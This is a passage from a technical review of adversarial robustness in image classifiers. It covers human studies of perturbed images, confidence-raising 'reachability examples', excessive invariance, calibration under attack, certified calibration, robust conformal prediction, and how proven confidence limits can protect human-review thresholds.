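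They then tested smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. People saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for how often they chose the version altered to make networks favour that class.

| The two versions | People | Chose the favoured version |
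|---|---|---|
| True class made more probable / less probable | 389 | 53–55% |
| Perturbed towards another class / same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Perturbed towards another class / towards a third class | 389 | 55–57% |

The top-row comparison is the closest to a reachability example, because both versions still show the true class. But people may have been avoiding the version with the lowered probability rather than choosing the one with the raised probability. Veerabadran and colleagues also point out that the perturbations might make a cat look more or less like a cat simply by sharpening or blurring it.

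All these effects on people are much weaker than those on networks. With changes of only two brightness steps, people in the bottom row's experiment chose the favoured version 52% of the time, the result expected if the perturbation determined 4 choices in 100 and they guessed the rest. A network not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People also made few errors classifying single altered images, even at 16 steps. It is reasonable to treat people's labels as fixed for perturbations this small.

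Larger perturbations can change which animal people see in a photograph. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people photographs for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animals each one showed. They used an adversarially trained network to design perturbations with an L2 size of up to 30. At that size, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the perturbation was aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

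Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network hardly affected people. The disruption varied little across viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. Still, disrupting people took perturbations about twice as large as those needed to disrupt a separately trained network of the same kind to the same degree.

An L2 size of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two photographs in the collection. But a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 colour values, changes each value by about 20 brightness steps. An L∞ limit of 8 steps, common in attacks on photographs, allows an L2 size of at most 12.2. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply to most of the attacks described in earlier sections.

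The previous section assumed that perturbed noise still looks like noise to people. Gaziv and colleagues also started from random noise, and people chose the targeted animal 70% of the time. Participants could not answer "none of these", and for some animals the images were often unconvincing. Still, a perturbation of this size can apparently make noise look like something recognizable.

### Whether people were fooled or the picture changed

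Elsayed and colleagues interpret these results as errors by the viewers, and count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the clean image. They reject defining adversarial examples by disagreement with human judgement, because nothing could then be an adversarial example for humans. The definition of a reachability example has this limitation. If a perturbation misleads a person and a network in the same way, the network's higher confidence matches what the person expects, so the perturbed image does not count as a reachability example.

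The other interpretation is that the perturbation adds a faint second animal and viewers are right to report it. This is more plausible for the large perturbations used by Gaziv and colleagues than for changes of two brightness steps. If most people call the changed image a bird, a network's increased confidence in "bird" is not misplaced.

Under either interpretation, researchers cannot safely use people's answer for the original image as the standard for every image in the norm ball. They also need to ask people about the altered image, and to report the viewing time and the question, since both affect the answer.

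### Some rises are right

A perturbation that raises a network's confidence can also help people recognize what is in an image. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered photographs of 16 kinds of animals, using projected gradient ascent to raise an adversarially trained network's raw score for the true class. People recognized the animals more accurately in the altered photographs, and their accuracy grew with the size of the perturbation. Standard methods for improving lighting and contrast didn't help, although they changed the images more.

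Talbot and colleagues also used the method to teach beginners to distinguish moth species, skin lesions and tissue samples. The training images started out easy and strongly enhanced, then became harder and less enhanced. Afterwards, the beginners' accuracy on ordinary images exceeded chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than a control group's. The order of the images may account for part of this gain.

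The same search can therefore produce a reachability example on one network and a clearer picture on another. The rise in probability alone doesn't show which has happened.

People's agreement on a label isn't enough either, because the strength of the evidence also depends on where the change came from. Talbot and colleagues used the true label to compute their perturbations. If someone who wants a blurred digit to be an "8" draws in the missing strokes, people will see an "8", but that is no evidence that the original writer meant one. A sharpening filter uses only the blurred image and makes the evidence already in it easier to read. If blur caused a network's low confidence, sharpening the digit should raise it.

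### Using the spread of human labels

Applying the evidence rule requires the shares h_j. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected these shares for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They asked 2,571 people to choose one of the ten classes for each image they saw, and received 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. If 38 of 51 people choose "cat" for an image, the share for that class is about 0.75.

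Networks trained on these shares instead of single labels were slightly more accurate on other CIFAR-10 images (84.5% compared with 83.5%) and much less confident when they were wrong. Peterson and colleagues also report that these networks resisted adversarial attacks better. But the shares describe only unaltered images, so they provide h_j(x) but not h_j(x̂).

Someone could collect answers for altered images in the same way, but 51 people would be too few to detect small differences. If the true share is 0.60, the measured share will typically be off by about 0.07. If 51 new people judge the altered image, a difference of less than about 0.19 between the two images' shares could easily be chance. Even if all 51 agree, the true share could be as low as 0.94, so their answers can't distinguish an expected probability of 0.95 from 0.99.

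The share of people who choose a label also differs from an expected probability. If 60% of people choose "cat", each person may be 60% sure of it, or 60% may be certain of "cat" and the rest certain of "dog". Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small that people disagree about them. People make few errors on sharp photographs, so a small number of answers would show little variation.

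For the cat picture from the first section, comparing the level of the network's confidence with the share of people who see a cat would make the perturbation look like an improvement. If everyone sees a cat, that share is 1, and the network's confidence moved closer to it, from 0.60 to 0.95. Comparing changes would still show the problem, because people's answers stayed the same while the network's confidence rose by 0.35. The change is the better measure of rigidity, but low starting confidence on an obvious cat is also a fault.

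### Asking people for a ceiling

None of the studies described here asked people how high they think a network's confidence could rise after a small change. The closest work asked whether people can predict the network's label. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can anticipate how machines will label adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. It fell to nearly chance level when the study controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. People who can't reliably predict the label seem unlikely to predict a probability well.

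Research on language models also suggests that stated ceilings would be unreliable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers from three older models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People saw the model's explanation but not the probability it assigned to the answer. With the models' usual explanations, people rated a right answer higher than a wrong one in only 59% to 60% of pairs. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs.

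Steyvers and colleagues then found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's confidence rose without useful new evidence, which is the kind of fault the evidence rule is meant to detect in a network. The wording experiment was more encouraging. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and matching the phrase to the model's own probability brought people's estimates closer to the truth.

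A study of ceilings would have to show people a picture, its current class probability and examples of the allowed changes, then ask for the highest probability they think such a change could produce. Their answers would depend on what they already know about neural networks. As adversarial examples become better known, people might expect large jumps. The same perturbation would then stop being a reachability example, even though the network hadn't changed. A stated ceiling can show whether a network would surprise its users, but it is a poor standard for how the network should behave.

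### When a network is too rigid

A network can also respond too little. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run backwards. It outputs the class scores and a second set of numbers that the classification ignores. They combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A search on an ordinary classifier produced nearly the same effect.

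These changes had no size limit, but the problem also occurs inside norm balls. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a network to resist small perturbations makes it more likely to ignore changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured this on handwritten digits with the help of 40 people. A program altered each digit to resemble a similar one from another class, and one researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

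| Largest change per pixel (L∞) | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the networks tested had a proof that 87% of test digits keep their correct original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network agreed with people on 63% of the program's images but only 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turn one digit into another.

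If a classifier provably labels every image in a ball "3", it can't give "5" a probability above one half on any of them, even an image that nearly everyone reads as a "5". A low maximum probability for "5" is desirable only if no image in the ball should get a higher one.

Choosing a smaller radius doesn't fully solve the problem, because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was invisible. A guarantee that a network's label stays the same under every change of that size would cover the harmless noise, but it would also require the network to give the pineapple photo the same label as the goldfinch photo.

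They also prove that the usual norms have no easy replacement. If a measure of distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as classifying images perfectly.

In one set of experiments, even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 per pixel ignored meaningful changes more often than an undefended network did. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

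## Why confidence limits matter for calibration and safety decisions

Many systems act on a classifier's prediction if its confidence is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise ask a person. This works only if the cases that need a person reliably get low confidence.

*Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* describes a car that hands control back to its driver when its network's confidence is below a threshold τ. The paper applies this case to adversarial and uncertainty examples, but it fits reachability examples just as well. Suppose τ is 0.95 and, in fog, the network predicts "clear road" with a confidence of 0.60. The car should hand over control. If a small perturbation raises the confidence to 0.95 without changing the prediction, the car keeps driving instead.

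### What gets past the threshold

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions. The system accepts 900, of which 27 are wrong, and holds back 100 for a person to check, of which 40 are wrong. At best, the person catches all 40 errors. Perturbations that raise confidence without changing labels can cause the system to accept those errors without review.

| | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Error rate among accepted | Held back |
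|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 900 | 27 | 3.0% | 100 |
| All 100 held-back cases raised above τ | 1,000 | 67 | 6.7% | 0 |
| Only the 40 wrong ones raised above τ | 940 | 67 | 7.1% | 60 |

The network's accuracy is 93.3% in every row. In the last row, an attacker who knows which predictions are wrong alters only 40 pictures. The person then checks 60 cases and finds no errors, which could suggest that the threshold is stricter than necessary and should be lowered.

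Lowering confidence can also do harm. Emde and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems monitor calibration as well as accuracy, and may withdraw a model when either looks abnormal. An attacker could therefore force a withdrawal by damaging calibration alone. They also give the example of a lender that sets prices by the estimated risk of default. If the lender underestimates the risk, it suffers unexpected defaults, and if it overestimates the risk, it loses customers to competitors.

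### Why good calibration does not prevent this

Even perfect calibration on unaltered pictures puts no limit on M_j(r).

Suppose that the 900 accepted predictions have a mean confidence of 0.97 and the 100 held-back ones 0.60, and that each group's accuracy equals its mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) computed over these two groups is then zero. If perturbations raise the confidence of the 100 to 0.97 as well, the mean confidence across all 1,000 predictions is 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.933. The ECE is then 0.037, which is lower than many networks' ECE on unaltered pictures.

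Raising an underconfident network's confidence can lower its expected calibration error (ECE), as the overconfidence attacks showed. Suppose a system accepts predictions with confidence of at least τ = 0.85 and holds back the rest for checking. Of 1,000 predictions, it accepts 900, with mean confidence 0.90 and 27 errors, and holds back 100, with mean confidence 0.50 and 40 errors. If each group is one bin, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.073. Raising the confidence of the 100 held-back predictions to 0.90 puts all 1,000 in the same bin and lowers the ECE to 0.033, but the number of unchecked errors rises from 27 to 67.

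Emde and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet50 on ImageNet and found that an attack of at most 2/255, which raised confidence without changing labels, cut the calibration error from 9.03% to 0.91%. The network must have been mostly underconfident, since raising its confidence narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Someone monitoring only the calibration error would have mistaken the attack for a tenfold improvement. To find out how many errors a confidence threshold lets through, an operator has to measure the error rate among the perturbed images it accepts.

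### The same threshold on a different scale

Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by one number T. Engineers choose T on held-out labelled data so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. T is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one.

T also changes the reach radius. In the linear example, the log-odds of "cat" start at 0.405 and the absolute weights add up to 20. Dividing the scores by T divides both numbers by T, so the reach radius for a threshold τ becomes

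ρ(τ) = (T · log(τ/(1 − τ)) − 0.405) / 20

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" for the original picture | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Distance at which the label flips | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Distance at which "cat" reaches 0.95 | 0.127 | 0.274 |
| Distance at which "cat" has risen by 0.35 | 0.127 | 0.200 |

The network with T = 2 ranks all pictures in the same order as before, although it looks more than twice as rigid in the third row. Pictures that used to get a confidence of 0.95 now get 0.81, so an operator who wants to accept the same pictures has to lower the threshold to 0.81. The distance to that threshold is 0.127, the same as before.

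The reverse happens to an underconfident network. With T = 0.5, confidence in "cat" reaches 0.95 at a distance of only 0.053. Correcting an adversarially trained network's calibration could therefore remove some of its apparent rigidity.

For a fair comparison between networks, τ should correspond to the same accuracy in each. For each network, one can choose the threshold at which, for example, 97% of the accepted clean predictions are correct, and then compare the distances to those thresholds. The share of cases each network accepts also matters, since a network can easily be accurate if it accepts very few.

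With more than two classes, temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes for each picture, but it can change the order of the pictures by confidence. Suppose the top class's logit is 2 above that of its one serious rival in picture A, and 4 above those of three equal rivals in picture B. The confidence is 0.88 for A and 0.95 for B. With T = 2, these become 0.73 and 0.71, so A now ranks above B. Changing the threshold can't undo this swap, which is another reason to compare networks by their accuracy on the pictures they accept.

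### Pictures near a boundary

Confidence is also less trustworthy on pictures with a small robustness radius, even unaltered ones. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, attacked each test picture to estimate this radius, the size of the smallest L2 perturbation that changes its label. They sorted the pictures by radius into ten equal-sized groups and compared confidence with accuracy on the unaltered pictures in each group. They tested one network each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

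Accuracy and confidence both rose with the distance, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally larger for pictures that were easy to attack and almost vanished for the hardest ones. On ImageNet, however, the group easiest to attack was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set reduced overfitting.

They also trained each network five times and found that the predicted probabilities varied most between runs for the pictures that were easiest to attack. A score that varies this much between training runs is a poor basis for deciding whether to call a person.

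As a remedy, Qin and colleagues adapt label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain answers. With Z classes and a smoothing level a, the target for the correct class is 1 − a + a/Z, or 0.91 for ten classes and a = 0.1. They give each of the ten groups its own smoothing level. During training, they compare the network's confidence with its accuracy on the matching group of validation pictures, and lower the target for that group if confidence is too high.

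This improved calibration more than uniform smoothing did, particularly on pictures that differed from the training data. It should also make a threshold rule send more of the vulnerable pictures to a person, because their confidence starts lower. But it does not limit how far a perturbation can raise that confidence. Qin and colleagues measured distances to a change of label, not to a confidence threshold.

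### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues ask how bad calibration can become if an attacker can perturb every picture in a test set. They first use randomized smoothing to get two certificates for each picture, one for the label and one for the confidence.

Confidence limits directly give the worst case for a form of the Brier score that averages (c − z)² over all predictions, where z is the confidence and c is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The score is worst when every right prediction has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong prediction has its highest. A right prediction with a lower confidence limit of 0.80 contributes at most 0.04, and a wrong prediction with an upper limit of 0.90 contributes at most 0.81.

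The ECE is harder to bound than the Brier score because errors within a group can cancel and a perturbation can move a prediction from one group to another. For example, a group might cover confidences from 0.45 to 0.55 and contain one right and one wrong prediction, each with a confidence that can lie anywhere in that range. The Brier score is worst when the right prediction has confidence 0.45 and the wrong one 0.55, but the ECE is then zero because the mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.50. If both predictions have confidence 0.55, the ECE is 0.05.

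Emde and colleagues therefore search simultaneously over the group each prediction falls into and its confidence within that group. Their solver takes a few minutes and found errors up to 0.2 higher than those found by a gradient search. But the solver may miss the true maximum, so they call the result "approximate". The result could be above the real worst case, because the confidence limits are loose, or below it, because the search is incomplete, so it isn't a certificate in the strict sense.

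They also fine-tuned networks on perturbations chosen to damage calibration. The table shows the approximate worst-case calibration error on CIFAR-10 for the best networks of each kind, counting only predictions with certified labels.

| L2 radius | Labels provably right | Ordinary adversarial training | Trained against the worst Brier score | Trained against the worst calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
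| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

The new training helped at the larger radii, but the limits there are still too weak to be of much use. With a calibration error of 42%, a network could be right about half as often as its confidence suggests. On ImageNet, the training improved the results by only 1% to 2%.

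For a threshold rule, the confidence limits of individual predictions are more informative than any average. In the earlier illustration, 40 of the 100 held-back predictions are wrong. If certificates show that only 15 of these 40 can reach τ, and that no label can change, then at most 27 + 15 = 42 errors can pass the threshold under any allowed perturbation. An operator can calculate this maximum on labelled test data without choosing groups.

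### Whether CalCErt gives a guarantee

Fillioux and colleagues propose a cheaper method, CalCErt, that works on any trained network with usable gradients. They divide predictions into groups by confidence and keep only those far enough from a group's edges that a perturbation should not move them into another group. For each group, they bound the gap between accuracy and mean confidence under perturbations of L2 size up to R:

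gap ≤ clean gap + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + L · R

Here m is the number of predictions in the group, α is the allowed error probability, set to 0.05, and L is the largest slope of the confidence among those predictions. For a group of 100 predictions with a clean gap of 0.03 and a slope of 0.5, the limit at R = 0.1 is 0.03 + 0.136 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.216.

Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt on eleven sets of small medical images, with Gaussian noise and four standard attacks at R = 0.1. On the eight sets whose test images resembled the validation images, the limit held in 90% to 99% of the groups. For comparison, they used the calibration error measured on noisy or attacked validation images as the limit, and this held in fewer than half of the groups. CalCErt did worse on the three sets whose test images differed from the validation images. With a ResNet18, its limit held in only 23% to 57%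 of the groups, depending on the attack.

The limits were also loose. For the smallest transformer, they differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.45 on average, so a group with a true gap of 0.05 might have a limit of about 0.4.

CalCErt's bound is not a strict guarantee, mainly because L is only the gradient at each unaltered picture, which Fillioux and colleagues call a first-order approximation. This approximation can miss a steep rise nearby, as it did for the toy network with max. A proven limit on the slope throughout the ball would fix this step, but methods that prove such limits do not yet scale to the networks the team tested.

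The middle term has a separate flaw. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's accuracy is likely to differ from its population's. Fillioux and colleagues use it to limit how far a perturbation can change accuracy, but perturbed pictures are not a random sample of the same population. In a group with confidence above one half, a true slope limit would make this harmless, because a class whose probability stays above one half remains the predicted class. In a group with confidence below one half, a perturbation could make every prediction wrong while barely changing the confidence.

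"Reachability Examples" describes the work as "an exploratory first step". Its confidence limits may still help identify groups whose confidence is easy to disturb, as long as nobody treats the limits as proofs.

### Robust conformal prediction

A system can report a set of labels that very probably includes the right one, instead of a single label with a confidence. Conformal prediction does this with any classifier. To get sets that contain the right label at least 90% of the time, we can take 1,000 labelled pictures the classifier was not trained on, list the probability it gives the right class of each, and find the 100th smallest value. If that value is 0.20, the set for a new picture contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20.

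The original cat picture has probabilities of 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", so its set contains "cat" and "dog". A system might act alone when the set has one label and ask a person when it has more. If a perturbation raises "cat" to 0.95 and lowers "dog" to 0.03, the set shrinks to "cat" and the system acts alone. If the animal is a dog, the set no longer contains the correct label.

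The 90% guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the 1,000 labelled ones, and an attacker breaks that assumption. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), researchers showed in 2022 that small L2 perturbations invalidate the guarantee. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that its prediction sets almost never contained the right label, even when the perturbations were very small.

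Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by using the same upper limit that rules out reachability examples. For each class j, the system computes an upper limit on M_j(r), the highest probability the class reaches within distance r of the picture it receives, and reports every class whose limit is at least 0.20. The original picture is within that distance, so the right class's probability on the original can't exceed its limit. If the right class would have been in the original's set, it is therefore also in the new one. In the example, "dog" has probability 0.30 on the original picture, so its limit is at least 0.30 and it stays in the set.

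The ball has to contain every picture the attacker could have started from. For L_p norms, this is the same ball that limits the attacker. For text, the two may differ, because if an attacker can insert words, the system has to consider deletions.

The drawback is larger sets, because a loose limit on M_j(r) includes classes that don't belong. In the extreme case, the system reports every class, so the set always contains the correct one but is useless.

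*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) computes the limits with little extra computation by using networks whose scores change by at most one unit per unit of L2 distance. Each raw score passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, with temperature T. The curve's slope is at most 1/(4T), so a perturbation of size r changes the result by at most r/(4T). On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, the prediction sets contained 111 of the 1,000 classes on average and included the right one 97.4% of the time. An earlier method based on 1,024 noisy copies per picture returned all 1,000 classes and took 7.9 seconds per picture, compared with 0.012 seconds for the newer method.

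A set of 111 classes is still too large for most decisions. For people who prefer small sets, Massena and colleagues also offer an audit of ordinary conformal prediction. They use separate labelled pictures to calculate the minimum rate at which the ordinary sets still contain the right label under attack. This minimum holds for all perturbation sizes at once, with a chosen level of certainty. They needed the separate pictures to avoid a mistake, similar to overfitting, that they found in two earlier guarantees.

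Other methods use randomized smoothing, which runs the classifier on many noisy copies of each picture. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski count the copies on which a class scores above a cut-off. They set the cut-off so that, for 90% of the labelled pictures, the right class passes on at least 60% of the copies. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a perturbation of L2 size 0.25 can lower a 60% share to no less than 40%. The system therefore reports every class that passes on at least 40% of the copies, with a small correction for sampling error. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies per picture were enough, while earlier methods needed thousands.

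Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use only one noisy copy of each picture. They bound the coverage, the chance that the set contains the right label, rather than each score. With the same noise and radius, a perturbation can lower a coverage of 96.3% to no lower than 90%, so they aim for 96.3% on unperturbed pictures. On ImageNet, the sets were about as large as those of the previous method with 64 to 128 copies. Processing 1,000 pictures with a large network took 33 seconds, compared with 71 minutes for 128 copies.

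With a single copy, the sets vary more from one run to the next, and the guarantee holds only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee.

### Whether the worst case matters in practice

Most inputs to most systems do not come from an attacker, so a limit on the worst perturbation may seem needlessly strict for them. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) make this argument for aviation in *DEM*. Before certification, safety engineers set a permissible probability of failure for each part of an aircraft. Guidance from federal agencies allows a probability of up to 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation for extremely improbable failures. Katz and colleagues therefore argue that a network can be robust enough even if harmful perturbations exist, provided they are rare enough.

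Their tool, DEM, applies a version of the threshold rule. It adds random perturbations to each input, counts how many leave the label unchanged, and passes the input to a human expert if the count is below the threshold for its class. They report that for some classes DEM detects adversarial inputs reliably enough to meet aviation requirements.

Random noise has little effect in high dimensions, so ordinary sensor noise should rarely produce a reachability example. This partly supports the view that a guarantee for nearly all random perturbations may be enough, and such a guarantee is far easier to obtain than a proof about the worst perturbation.

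*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) relaxes the guarantee differently, still allowing the worst perturbation of each input but letting a small share of inputs fail. Its method, ProxC, replaces a computationally heavy certificate with a fast test, such as whether confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. ProxC sets the threshold using unlabelled pictures so that, on average, the test approves a changed label for at most a chosen share of inputs.

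On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14 and a permitted share of 5%, ProxC approved 56.1% of the pictures using one network run per picture. Randomized smoothing certified 70.1% using 1,950 runs per picture. Running the full certificate on the pictures ProxC had rejected raised its approval rate to 72.4%, with an average of 779 runs per picture. These counts exclude the 50 runs each method used to choose the label.

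The 5% is an average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it need not hold for any particular input, class or group. If 5% of pictures are vulnerable and an attacker submits only those, every attack could succeed without violating the guarantee. ProxC also counts only changed labels as failures, so if a perturbation raises a wrong prediction above the threshold without changing it, ProxC approves the picture and records no failure.

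Some people have good reasons to look for such inputs. A loan applicant, for example, gains from a better score. Harmful perturbations are rare under random noise, but that offers little protection against someone who searches for them.

Even without an attacker, very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by sampling. Suppose a camera system classifies ten pictures per second, or 36,000 per hour, and every error counts as a failure. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per picture. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test about 10¹⁴ independent random pictures without an error. Most errors do not endanger an aircraft, so the real requirement is less extreme, but sampling alone is unlikely to show that a system meets it.

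A proven confidence limit can replace part of that testing because it covers every perturbation in a ball. An operator can apply it as a stricter threshold by letting the system act alone only if its confidence provably stays at or above τ everywhere within distance r of the received picture. If a perturbation of size r or less produced that picture, the original is also in the ball and would have passed τ too. Such a perturbation therefore can't get a case accepted that the system would otherwise have sent to a person.

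In the linear example, a perturbation of size r changes the log-odds by at most 20r. To protect a threshold of 0.95 against changes of 0.02 per pixel, or about five brightness steps, the operator must raise the threshold to log-odds of 2.944 + 0.4, which is a probability of 0.966. People then also have to check the cases between 0.95 and 0.966. For a network smoothed with noise of width 0.5, protecting against an L2 perturbation of 0.25 means raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.984.

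Predictions accepted under such a rule can still be wrong. In the earlier illustration, 27 of the 900 accepted predictions were wrong despite high confidence on unaltered pictures, and some of them would pass the stricter threshold too. A safety argument still needs an error rate measured on clean inputs and evidence that real disturbances stay within r.
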